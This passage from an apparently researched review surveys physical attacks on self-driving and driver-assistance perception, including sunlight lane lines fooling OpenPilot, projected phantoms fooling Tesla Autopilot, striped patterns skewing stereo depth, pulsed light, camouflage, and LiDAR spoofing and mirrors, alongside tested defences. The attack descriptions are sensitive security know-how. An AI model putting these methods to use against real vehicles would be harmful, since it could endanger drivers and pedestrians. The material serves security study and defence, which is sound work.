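OpenPilot treated a single false line as a lane marking, but the car soon returned to the real lines or the kerb and never made a dangerous manoeuvre. When there were two parallel false lines, it followed the false lane between them and left the real one. Longer lines worked better, and faster cars generally needed longer ones, probably because they pass a line of a given length sooner. The longest lines tested had an average success rate of 93.3%, equivalent to 14 of the 15 combinations of scenario and speed.

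The researchers moved a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, by hand on a miniature road past two bright lines cast by a lamp. OpenPilot replaced one real line with a false one, then replaced the other real line too. It made the first error after 63.5 centimetres under the dimmest light and after about 10 centimetres under the brightest. OpenPilot's steering commands didn't move the device, so the experiment tested perception without feedback from steering.

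The field test did include the control loop. The team mounted a Comma 3X in a 2022 Honda Civic and marked out a mock lane in a controlled area, where real sunlight formed two false lines across the lane. OpenPilot detected the real lines at first, then switched to the false ones one after the other and steered the car into cardboard barriers. No other test in this study or the patch study used a physical pattern to steer a real car.

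The experiment is weak evidence about public roads. The paper doesn't report the car's speed or the number of runs, but the mock lane was only 20 metres long, so the car was probably moving slowly. The lane was 1.6 metres wide, less than half the width of an ordinary American lane and narrower than the Civic. OpenPilot may abandon such a lane more easily, since the car can't fit between its lines. The result shows that the attack can work with real light, a real camera and a real car, but not how often it would work in traffic.

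The attack also requires the right sunlight. Using five years of solar data from five American cities, the team estimated that the light would be suitable for about 2% to 17% of daylight time, depending on the city and the height of the object casting the shadow. This estimate assumes a suitable place beside the road. The limited hours may not matter to an attacker who can wait. Most participants in the team's video study did not notice the lines.

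### Filtering the image or tracking the lane

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested two kinds of defence on images in which the attack had already succeeded. The first, preprocessing, alters each image before it reaches the lane detector to try to destroy the misleading pattern. Adding random noise or blurring the image stopped almost none of the attacks. Reducing the number of brightness levels stopped at most about 18%. Extreme JPEG compression stopped the most, 39% to 45%, but it visibly damaged the image and would probably harm normal lane keeping. Milder compression usually stopped fewer than 25%.

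Sato and colleagues had found much the same when they tested similar filters, and one based on a neural network, against the dirty road patch. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. Such filters work best against faint changes to individual pixels. A strip of sunlight is as large and bright as a painted line, so a filter strong enough to remove it is likely to remove real markings too.

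The second defence used a Kalman filter to track lanes over several images. The filter predicts each line's next position from its earlier ones, then combines that prediction with the new detection, so a line that suddenly appears somewhere else has less influence. Tracking prevented the system from accepting the false line in 58.5% to 68.0% of cases, depending on the detector.

That still lets through about a third or more of the false lines. Sunlight on a road, like paint, stays in place from one image to the next, so a tracker may come to accept it. A stricter tracker would reject more false lines but respond more slowly to real changes, such as temporary markings at roadworks.

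Tracking may protect driving better than these figures suggest, because OpenPilot left its lane in the simulations only when it accepted two false lines. If tracking blocked each line independently, both would get through in about 10% to 17% of cases. The true figure is probably higher because the two lines share the same light and shape. The team did not test whether tracking would have kept a car in its lane.

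Other defences would add information that the pattern cannot change so easily. *WIP*, a workshop paper by Sato, Shen and colleagues, proposed checking detected lanes against a detailed map, which Level 2 systems generally lacked at the time. A mismatch would not always mean an attack, because a car can misjudge its position on the map. The check is weaker still if the vehicle builds the map from its own sensors as it drives. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on such maps with subtle interference from the roadside.

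## Projected images, pulsed light and patterns that falsify distance

MohajerAnsari and colleagues used sunlight to make a false lane line. An attacker with a projector can also put a picture of a person on the road. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020), a team led from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, call this a phantom, meaning a flat image, projected onto a surface or displayed on a screen, that driving software treats as a solid object. A projected pedestrian has the same outline and proportions as the pedestrians in a detector's training pictures. Those pictures rarely include projections labelled as fake, so the detector usually hasn't been trained to tell a projection from a real person.

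### Why a car brakes for a picture

The Tesla Model X in the team's tests braked for a picture on the road, even though it had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors. Those sensors should be able to distinguish a picture from a real object, because a picture has no depth.

The likely reason is that hitting a person is far worse than braking for nothing. Suppose it is 1,000 times as bad. Braking is then the better choice whenever the chance that the person is real exceeds about 1 in 1,000. People reflect radar weakly, so a missing radar echo is unlikely to push the chance that low. Ben Nassi made a similar point in Americans for BGU's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot* (2020), a reprint of a Wired report. He said that if a system ignored everything its other sensors failed to confirm, "you will probably have some accidents."

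### Phantoms on the road and in advertisements

The earliest tests used a device that only informs the driver. Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), in *MobilBye*, fitted a Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera with a small display for warnings and speed limits. They projected speed limit signs onto a screen and drove towards it. The device accepted signs in the wrong colours, even black and white, but rejected signs in all seven wrong shapes tested. It also accepted some limits that no real sign shows, displaying 88 as 80 and 190 as 110.

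A projection lasting a tenth of a second was enough to fool the system. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* gives a similar figure of about 125 milliseconds at 60 km/h, the time a car takes to travel about two metres. The attack worked at any hour, but best in the evening and at night, when there is less daylight to wash out the projection. In the last test, a drone carried the projector along a city street with a speed limit of 30 km/h, and the Mobileye display showed a limit of 90 km/h.

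Autopilot controls the car, so phantoms had more serious effects on the Model X. On a closed road, with cruise control set to 18 mph, the car detected a projected pedestrian and slowed to 14 mph. Other phantoms made it steer into the oncoming lane. The team also projected a stop sign in front of the car for durations from 41 milliseconds to one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds.

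*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) describes an attack on an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) using a stop sign hidden in an advertisement. The advertisement played on a television beside a closed campus road, which stood in for a hacked digital billboard, and the sign appeared in a corner of the picture for half a second. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. Radar could not have determined whether the sign was real, because only a camera can read a sign.

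These attacks made production cars manoeuvre, which few of the attacks on signs and lane lines did. However, the driving tests were demonstrations without success rates, and slowing by 4 mph is a mild reaction. The two generations of Tesla hardware are also years old, so the results are weak evidence about current cars.

An attentive driver would see a projected pedestrian, though probably as a patch of light on the asphalt. The stop sign in the advertisement is much easier to miss. The researchers wrote software to find the parts of a video that draw the least attention, so they could put the sign there. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, predicted in the Wired report that the driver "won't even notice at all" and would not understand why the car had reacted. Nobody had measured this, but the sign would be gone by the time a driver looked for a cause.

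### Telling a phantom from a real sign

Nassi and colleagues also built software to detect phantoms from the camera image alone. The first version examined an object's context, surface and reflected light, and reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen phantom a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real object.

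The later version, GhostBusters, divides the work among four small neural networks:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign cut out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network receives the sign itself, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- The light network uses brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
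- The depth network uses movement between frames. As the car drives, a real sign on a pole shifts against the scene behind it, while a projected sign moves with its wall.

A final network combines the four networks' results. According to *Phantom of the ADAS*, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms without flagging any real signs, while a single network trained on the same pictures detected 97.6%. The check took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign, fast enough for a moving car. Four networks that rely on different evidence would also be harder to fool, and GhostBusters withstood the team's attacks better than any of its component networks.

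The absence of false alarms is the most important result, because each false alarm could make a car ignore a real stop sign, but it is also the least certain. The researchers chose the detection threshold to produce zero false alarms on their data, and the test set had only 5,108 pictures. If half of those showed real signs, a true error rate as high as 1 in 850 could still produce no errors in the test. The pictures came from night driving, and the phantoms were road signs projected onto nine surfaces. The result is therefore weak evidence about projected pedestrians or signs hidden in advertisements.

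### How stripes change a measured distance

A phantom adds an object to the scene. Other patterns leave a real object in view but make the car measure its distance wrongly. Stereo cameras are vulnerable to this because of the way they compare the pictures from their two lenses. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same place:

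*distance = focal length × baseline / disparity*

The disparity is the difference, in pixels, between the object's positions in the two pictures. The baseline is the gap between the lenses, and the focal length, also in pixels here, describes how strongly they magnify. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) gives 0.3 metres as a common baseline in self-driving systems. With that baseline and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, focal length times baseline is 300, and dividing by a disparity of 20 pixels puts a car 15 metres away.

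To find the disparity, a standard algorithm takes a small block of pixels from the left picture and slides it along the same row of the right picture to find the best match. A block from a number plate usually matches in only one place. But if the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, the block matches just as well 8 pixels to either side, and again at 16.

| Where the block matches | Disparity | Calculated distance |
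|---|---|---|
| Two repeats off, larger disparity | 36 pixels | 8.3 m |
| One repeat off, larger disparity | 28 pixels | 10.7 m |
| Correct place | 20 pixels | 15 m |
| One repeat off, smaller disparity | 12 pixels | 25 m |
| Two repeats off, smaller disparity | 4 pixels | 75 m |

Because the formula divides by the disparity, a match one repeat off can make the car appear 10 metres farther away but only 4.3 metres closer. Driving closer does not remove the error. The disparity and the stripe spacing grow in proportion, so the false distance remains the same multiple of the true one as long as the algorithm keeps matching the same wrong repeat.

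In theory these matches score equally, so small imperfections determine which one the system picks. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how the cameras divide a scene into pixels and how the system calibrates its two pictures. For example, if the correct match falls between two pixels and a wrong one falls exactly on a pixel, the wrong one can score higher.

An earlier attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), also relied on mismatches but used only light. Software paired two separate light sources as if they were one object, which created a false obstacle close to the camera.

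### What the stereo attacks achieved

Bhupathiraju and colleagues produced their errors of up to 20 metres on the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. They also tested Intel's RealSense D435 camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combined stereo with LiDAR. The neural networks had a similar weakness, although they don't simply slide a block along a row. The attacker didn't need an optimised pattern or machine learning for any of these attacks.

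University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a real driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Part of the vehicle then appeared too close to the test car, which ran a widely used self-driving software framework, and half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking. The tests at speeds up to 40 km/h took place in the CARLA simulator. The real test is good evidence that a brief error in distance can trigger braking, but the research vehicle's software may lack safeguards that a manufacturer would add.

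Needless braking mainly endangers the vehicles behind. A pattern that made an obstacle appear 20 metres farther away could be worse, because the car might brake too late.

People nearby could see a checkerboard of light on the back of a car, but they would have only half a second to work out what it is. Ordinary stripes would attract no attention. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that a striped fence can cause the same error without any attacker. A driver whose car braked beside one would have little reason to suspect the fence was the cause.

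Existing defences failed against the attack, so the team developed one that uses the similarity scores from the matching process. Several almost equal scores are a sign of a repeating pattern, so the software can avoid selecting a false distance when it finds them. Because this defence detects the repetition that causes the error, it should also help with fences.

Software that estimates distance from a single camera does no such matching, but printed textures can mislead it. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, 2024) reports errors of over 10 metres from such textures on model vehicles.

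### Pulsed light that spoils the image

An attack can also damage the camera image before detection software processes it. A single exposure long enough to show a pedestrian in deep shade would turn a bright sky white. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. In one commercial design, the exposures last about 0.8, 6 and 50 milliseconds. Merging them works well only if the lighting stays steady throughout.

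In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a rapidly pulsing lamp to disrupt the merging of long and short exposures into one picture. The pulses add different amounts of light to each exposure, and a long exposure is generally more likely to capture them than a short one. The exposures then record inconsistent brightness for the same scene, and the merged picture can be too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

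The extra light can make a picture darker. In a dim room, a Wyze security camera produced pictures with a median brightness of 11.2. Steady light raised this to 68.2 and randomly timed flashes raised it to 81.5, but the attack's pulses lowered it to 9.0, so their timing mattered as well as their strength.

Other cameras reacted differently. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames lost at least 80% of their brightness, but a Kodak camera and a Raspberry Pi AI Camera mostly produced brighter pictures. The iPhone loss was measured against the scene lit by a steady lamp, so it overstates how much the attack darkened the original scene. On a camera that wasn't using HDR, 27% of frames also lost at least half of their brightness, so HDR can't explain the whole effect.

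Daylight is a strong defence. In simulation, the attack changed the brightness of daytime images by less than about 8%, even at the closest range. It was much stronger at night but weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres.

The researchers tested the attack on a parked car, aiming the lamp straight at a Comma 3X running OpenPilot from a few metres in front. Without the attack, OpenPilot displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way. Under the pulsed light, it displayed no path. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. The areas around a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter instead, with glare nearby.

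Domeke and colleagues do not claim that OpenPilot failed to detect any of these objects, because they could not observe its internal processing. Because the car was parked, the tests also cannot show how the attack would affect driving. The missing path could mean that the system would stop steering and alert the driver, which would be safer than steering in the wrong direction.

This is probably the easiest of these attacks to notice, because a person on the scene would see a bright lamp pointing at the car from close range in the dark, even if the pulses were too fast to see. The cause of the car's behaviour would be harder to guess, since few people would expect more light to produce a darker picture. However, the Comma 3X shows its camera image on a screen, and a dark band appeared there during the attack, so a driver who glanced at it would have a clue.

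The team's proposed defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards one that doesn't fit the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. The defence had a fairly easy task, because the team corrupted only the longest of three exposures. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per picture, more than twice the 50 milliseconds OpenPilot has between pictures.

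### Camouflage that imitates a lane change

A pattern on a vehicle can falsify the vehicle's path as well as its distance. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed camouflage that makes a parked or slower vehicle appear to cut in front of a passing self-driving car. The passing car's cameras record the fixed pattern from a slightly different angle in each image, and the researchers optimised it so that each new angle would shift the vehicle's detected position a little farther towards the passing car's path. The later stages of the driving system treat this shift as movement into the car's path, as they do with a ghost car spoofed into LiDAR, and the planner brakes.

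Over three images, the average shift grew from 12 to 29 to 52 centimetres. These shifts caused hard braking in 55% of tests with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software and 62% with another. The highest rate, 87.5%, came from just eight scenes with vans, the same scenes the researchers had used to design the camouflage.

All of these results are simulated. The researchers added the camouflage digitally to nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and calculated how the software would respond. The attack depends heavily on knowing the target's detector. When they tested camouflage made for one detector on another, the final shift was at most 13 centimetres.

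Printed camouflage can hide a real vehicle from detectors, which is a simpler goal than creating a false cut-in. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered a full-size Audi with a printed pattern and photographed it from various angles and distances. In black-box tests, detectors missed the car in 51% of the cases where they had detected it in normal paint. A hiding attack succeeds if the detector loses the car in any way, whereas a false cut-in requires the detector to keep reporting the car with a small error that grows steadily in one direction. Dirt, reflections or slightly wrong printed colours could easily disrupt that error, so the Audi result is only limited evidence that a false cut-in would work.

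A passer-by might take the unusual pattern on the vehicle for advertising. The driver of the passing car could also see the pattern, but would see that the vehicle was staying where it was. They would see nothing on the road to explain why their own car had braked hard.

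## Laser spoofing of LiDAR and attacks on combined sensors

LiDAR can distinguish a pedestrian projected onto the road from a real one because it measures distance, and the road under the image is still flat. This is one reason Level 4 vehicles rely on it heavily. But LiDAR uses light to measure distance, so an attacker can falsify its measurements by shining light into the sensor.

### False echoes

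A LiDAR fires a laser pulse, times the echo and calculates the distance:

*distance = speed of light × delay / 2*

The pulse travels to the object and back, so the object's distance is half the distance the pulse travels. A delay of 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 metres away. The LiDAR repeats the measurement in thousands of slightly different directions, and each result adds a point to the point cloud.

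The formula doesn't account for where the light came from. Suppose a wall stands 30 metres away, and an attacker's pulse reaches the sensor 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires. If the false pulse is stronger than the real echo, the LiDAR records a point at 15 metres instead of 30. In a creation attack, which LiDAR researchers call injection, the attacker produces enough of these points to form the shape of a car or a wall.

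The same effect can hide an object, which is called removal. A false pulse that replaces a pedestrian's echo erases the pedestrian's point and creates a false one, which can land almost anywhere else. Some early attacks moved the points far into the distance, or so close to the sensor that it discarded them as too near to measure.

Injection requires much better timing. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres, so if the pulses are badly timed, a false wall becomes a scattered cloud of points. An attacker who waits for the LiDAR's pulse and then fires back can't make a false object appear closer than the attacker, because the LiDAR's pulse takes time to arrive and the attacker's pulse takes just as long to return. To put a wall right in front of the vehicle, the attacker has to predict when and in which direction the LiDAR will fire. This was possible with first-generation LiDARs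 because they scanned in a fixed, repeating order.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Newer LiDARs have features that make prediction harder. Manufacturers added them mainly to stop the LiDARs on nearby vehicles from interfering with each other.

Timing randomisation varies when the LiDAR fires each pulse. If a pulse can leave up to 100 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker expects, a false point meant to appear at 30 metres could appear anywhere between 15 and 45 metres, and the next point will appear somewhere else in that range.

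Pulse fingerprinting helps the sensor recognise its own light. Some models send two pulses for each measurement and vary the gap between them. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but researchers believe the sensor rejects echoes with the wrong gap.

In 2024, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues published the first large comparison, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, which tested nine LiDARs from both generations. On the VLP-16, a first-generation model, they injected more than 6,000 points and drew recognisable shapes, including a car, a pedestrian and text. They could not draw chosen shapes on any of the other eight. Earlier studies had mostly tested the VLP-16, which made precise injection look more widely possible than it was.

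Removal still worked because it doesn't need precise timing. The team's removal attack sends pulses so rapidly that one is likely to arrive whenever the LiDAR is waiting for an echo. The LiDAR then records random distances, which scatter a real object's points so that the detector finds nothing there, though they couldn't form a fake wall. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five cars from a detector used in Apollo, an open-source self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

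Fingerprinting was a better defence. In later indoor tests on two fingerprinted models, the same attack removed only about 20% of the points at best, when pulses in its rapid stream happened to have the right gap between them. A longer fingerprint would be harder to match, but the extra pulses would either use more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or leave less power for measuring distant objects.

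Those later tests come from a 2025 study by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. The researchers also developed a stronger attack that sends pulses only while the LiDAR is scanning the target. Because the laser is idle between these scans, it can fire faster during them. The attack removed 96% of the points on one fingerprinted model and 100% on the other. It is a grey-box attack because the attacker must know something about the scan's timing.

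### Tests on moving vehicles

Earlier tests on moving targets had reached only about 5 km/h. In the 2025 study, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof at up to 60 km/h along a private road. The attack started from the roadside when the car was about 110 metres away, and was meant to hide a pedestrian standing two metres from the driving lane. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, compared with drives without an attack.

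| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128 (fingerprinted), attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

In the Horizon tests, the software never missed the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack. Under attack, it almost always missed the pedestrian until the car was within 20 metres. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so a car at that speed that detects the pedestrian any later can't stop in time.

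The AT128 result is weaker than it looks, because at 20 to 30 metres, the distance that matters most for braking, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The team blamed the drop in success at close range on its equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's pulses. Driving faster did not protect the car from either version of the attack.

The team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system. The vehicle's LiDAR was an older model with a predictable scan. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable SUV. During the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable at 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for an injected wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

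These experiments show a perception failure at road speed and a collision at walking pace, but not a collision at road speed. The self-driving vehicle detected obstacles only by grouping LiDAR points that were close together, a method probably simpler than the software in a commercial robotaxi.

The attack needs costly, specialised equipment that can find a small sensor from far away and keep a laser on it as it moves. It also needs a clear line of sight, which a passing lorry could block. The researchers assumed a flat, straight road and knew the height of the sensor. They saw no major technical obstacle to attacking vehicles on public roads, though they noted that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures. According to Keio University's *Discovery of a Method to Disable Autonomous Driving Sensors* (2025), the team told LiDAR manufacturers about the weakness and gave them time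 to respond before publishing.

A vehicle may be able to respond safely to this kind of removal without blocking it. Real surfaces rarely produce a patch of random distances, so software could recognise the noise and slow the vehicle down. The software still wouldn't detect the pedestrian, but the noise would be evidence that the LiDAR had a blind spot. Sato and colleagues recommend such a check but did not build one.

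### Better detectors and phantom cars

Most spoofing studies used older detection software. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, June 2026) tested nine more recent detectors on simulated attacks. It altered the LiDAR points in 195 recorded drives from Waymo's public data, each about 20 seconds long, to match what spoofing hardware had achieved in earlier experiments.

When the simulated attack removed every point in the target's direction, each detector missed the target car at least 94% of the time. When about a tenth of the points remained, the detectors missed it between 50% and 77% of the time. The three detectors that scored highest on ordinary driving data resisted this weaker attack best. All three combine several scans, so they can use earlier evidence of the car.

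Injecting phantom objects nearly reversed the detectors' ranking. In the hardest test with a phantom parked car, the detector that scored worst under ordinary conditions reported the phantom 32% of the time, while the three that scored best reported it 46% to 54%.

Zhang and colleagues think a common training method is responsible. To give a detector more cars to learn from, developers often copy a car's LiDAR points from one recording and paste them into another. Some of the pasted cars stand where a real laser could not have reached them, but training still rewards the detector for reporting them, and a spoofed car is likewise a set of points that doesn't belong in the scene. The evidence is indirect. The team gave one detector an extra memory of the scene, which helped against removal but not against injection, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the cause.

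These figures depend on the scoring rule, which counted a detection only if the reported box and the true box shared at least 70% of the volume they covered together. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size would fail if it were more than about 0.8 metres too far forward or back. The rule therefore counted some slightly misplaced detections as successful removals and left out phantoms reported in slightly the wrong place.

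The detectors also recovered quickly. One that combines four scans missed the car about 90% of the time when all four were spoofed, but only about 15% of the time once the newest scan was clean. To hide a car, an attacker therefore has to keep spoofing with few interruptions, much as they would to hide a road sign. All these results come from simulations, and the team has not yet checked them with real spoofing hardware.

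### Mirrors

An attacker can also mislead a LiDAR with a mirror instead of a laser. Most surfaces scatter light in many directions, so some of it returns to the sensor, but a mirror reflects nearly all of it in one direction. If that direction is away from the sensor, the LiDAR may receive no echo from the mirror or anything behind it.

If the redirected pulse hits another object, it can return by way of the mirror. The LiDAR then calculates the distance as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line:

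*measured distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to object*

If a mirror 10 metres from the LiDAR reflects its laser onto a wall 8 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR records a surface 18 metres away in the direction of the mirror. A wall beside the road can therefore appear as an obstacle in the vehicle's path.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with ordinary mirrors. With the vehicle parked, a mirror in front of a traffic cone removed the cone from the point cloud at every angle they tried. The mirror redirected the pulses to the ground, so the software marked the cone's position as free road. This makes the attack harder to detect than laser removal, which leaves noise behind. However, the cone was only four metres away, and the researchers did not report any test in which the vehicle drove itself towards it.

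Researchers tested phantom obstacles on a Kia Soul driving itself at 8 km/h with Autoware. In every successful attack, the car stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there. The detector labelled one phantom a vehicle with 74% confidence. In some arrangements the phantom appeared well before a turn, and in others it appeared so late that the car braked abruptly.

In a simulation, a phantom object made a car brake from about 25 km/h to a stop in roughly a second, and the car behind hit the braking car. The crash was partly due to the rear car, which ran simple following software and reacted late.

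Thermal imaging can reveal the attack. A phantom has no temperature of its own, and in the team's thermal images the mirror was a cool rectangle on a warmer road. The method works less well when the mirror and the road are at similar temperatures, or when the mirror is small or far away. *MirrorGuard* (2026) is a more recent defence against such attacks.

### False positions on the map

Self-driving vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In a process called scan matching, software shifts and rotates the newest scan until it fits a stored map or earlier scans as closely as possible. It looks for the movement *T* that makes this sum smallest:

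sum over points *i* of (distance from *T*(pᵢ) to the nearest matching point)²

Here pᵢ is a point in the new scan and *T*(pᵢ) is its position after the movement. Some surroundings determine the vehicle's position more precisely than others. On a street between long, smooth walls, moving the scan sideways makes the fit much worse, but sliding it forwards barely changes the fit. A few poles and corners may then be all that determines the vehicle's position along the street. An attacker who hides them, or adds a false wall, can shift the calculated position.

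*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this outdoors on a small ground vehicle. Removal caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, depending on which of three algorithms calculated the position. Injection caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. Even the smallest error is several times the distance the dirty road patch had to move a car to make it touch a lane line.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers assumed that the vehicle found its position by LiDAR alone and followed a known route. They also limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, so the vehicle had fewer distant landmarks it could use to correct the error.

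*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, removed some of these advantages. Its false walls kept changing distance, and the attack worked in places with plenty of landmarks. In simulation, it caused errors of at least three metres in 87% of trials, compared with 23% for a wall that didn't move. In an indoor experiment with real hardware, the success rate was nearly 100% for all three algorithms tested. That figure comes from processing the recorded data 100 times with different random settings, so it is weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks. The LiDAR was also a VLP-16, the model most vulnerable to injection.

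The same paper proposes a defence based on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle, and on wheel sensors. A laser aimed at the LiDAR doesn't affect either. The software compares the movement calculated from LiDAR with the movement these other sensors measured:

*D = w₁ × difference in direction + w₂ × difference in speed*

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each difference counts. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores its LiDAR-based position and estimates its movement from the other sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the system detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing.

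This can protect a vehicle only for a short time, because small inertial errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.02 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½ × 0.02 × 10² = 1 metre after 10 seconds, which is enough to cross a lane line. Wheel sensors can slow this drift. Nagata and colleagues also found it hard to choose the best weights for a route they didn't know in advance.

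### Whether combining sensors solves the problem

A common response to all these attacks is that a vehicle with several kinds of sensor can check one against another. Fooling a camera and a LiDAR at once should be much harder than fooling either alone.

Cao, Wang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). They used the fact that an object's shape affects both where laser pulses bounce back from and how its outline and shading look in a camera image. With full knowledge of the detection software, they searched for shapes that both sensors' detectors would miss, including a slightly deformed traffic cone. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the combined systems they tested. They also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real sensors, but they tested crashes only in simulation, where the vehicle hit the object in every run.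 These success rates don't show whether people would notice anything odd about the cone.

Other attacks don't need to fool the camera at all. Researchers led by Miroslav Pajic at Duke University used the fact that a single camera records direction but not distance. A point at sideways position *X*, height *Y* and distance *Z* appears in the image at:

(*f* × *X*/*Z*, *f* × *Y*/*Z*)

where *f* is the focal length. If all three coordinates double, the point stays in the same place in the image. False LiDAR points several metres in front of or behind a real car can therefore line up with the car in the camera image, and a check that compares only their image positions finds no conflict. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that a few such points could shift a car's perceived position by several metres. Adaptive cruise control could then react as if the car ahead had slowed down or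 sped up.

ATLAS, which is more recent, tested nine detectors, including one that combines LiDAR with cameras. Its simulated attacks changed only the LiDAR data. When the attack removed all the points in the target's direction, the combined detector missed the car every time at the benchmark's level of precision, even though the camera images were intact. It also reported the hardest phantom parked car 37% of the time, slightly more often than the simplest LiDAR-only detector. This is only one model, and another design might give the camera more influence.

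Two of the three positioning algorithms in the 2026 experiment also combined LiDAR with inertial data, and the attack defeated both. The inertial defence did better because it kept the LiDAR and inertial estimates separate and checked whether they agreed.

The software then has to decide what to do when the sensors disagree. In the simplest case, a vehicle has two sensors and one fixed rule:

| Rule | To hide an obstacle, an attacker must fool | To create an obstacle, an attacker must fool |
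|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects an obstacle | Both sensors | Either sensor |
| Brake only if both sensors detect it | Either sensor | Both sensors |

Neither rule protects against both kinds of attack. Real systems weigh the evidence more finely, but they face the same trade-off. Yahia and colleagues point out that sensors often disagree even when there is no attack. At night, for example, a camera may miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects.

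Combining sensors therefore makes attacks harder without ruling them out. It probably helps most against attacks that hide real obstacles, provided the vehicle brakes whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle. However, this rule also makes the vehicle brake more often for obstacles that aren't there.

### What someone watching the road would see

A spoofing laser uses infrared light, which people can't see, and it leaves no mark on the road. But a pedestrian hidden from the LiDAR is still visible to anyone watching the road, so a human supervisor is, in principle, a good check on this kind of attack.

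It is difficult for the supervisor to tell that the vehicle has failed to detect a pedestrian. A car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes fairly gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 46 metres to stop. Until it is that close to a pedestrian in its lane, the car may behave identically whether or not it has detected them. If the supervisor must start braking at least 20 metres from the pedestrian to stop in time, they have 26 metres, or about 1.6 seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing and brake.

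When an injected wall or a phantom from a mirror makes the car brake, the driver sees it stop on an empty road. A mirror might be visible at the roadside, but few people would connect it with the braking. A false position could be easier to notice, because a watching driver can see the car drifting towards a lane line.

Many of the vehicles that depend most on LiDAR have no such driver. A passenger in a robotaxi may see the pedestrian but have no way to steer or brake, and the vehicle won't request remote assistance for an obstacle it hasn't detected.

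## How the vehicle's own safeguards handle a false perception

A robotaxi that fails to detect a pedestrian won't request human help, so its own software has to catch the error, and it often can. Tracking, sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors) or planning may discard a false detection before it affects the brakes, though they can also prolong the error or make it worse.

### Tracking and braking distance

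Tracking software usually starts following an object only after the detector has reported it in several images in a row, and drops it only after several images without it. The self-driving system Apollo starts tracking an object after 4 images and drops it after 6 without it, while one research tracker waits for 40 before dropping it. At 20 images a second, a car travelling at 35 mph covers about 5 metres in 6 images and 31 metres in 40.

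The tracker drops a real stop sign only after an unbroken run of misses. If an attacker's patch hides the sign in 90% of images, and each image is independent, the chance of six misses in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The chance of 40 in a row is 1.5%. Spatial memorisation, which several production cars use for signs, is even harder to defeat. But tracking also helps a creation attack, because a tracker that has accepted a ghost car keeps it through short gaps in the attack.

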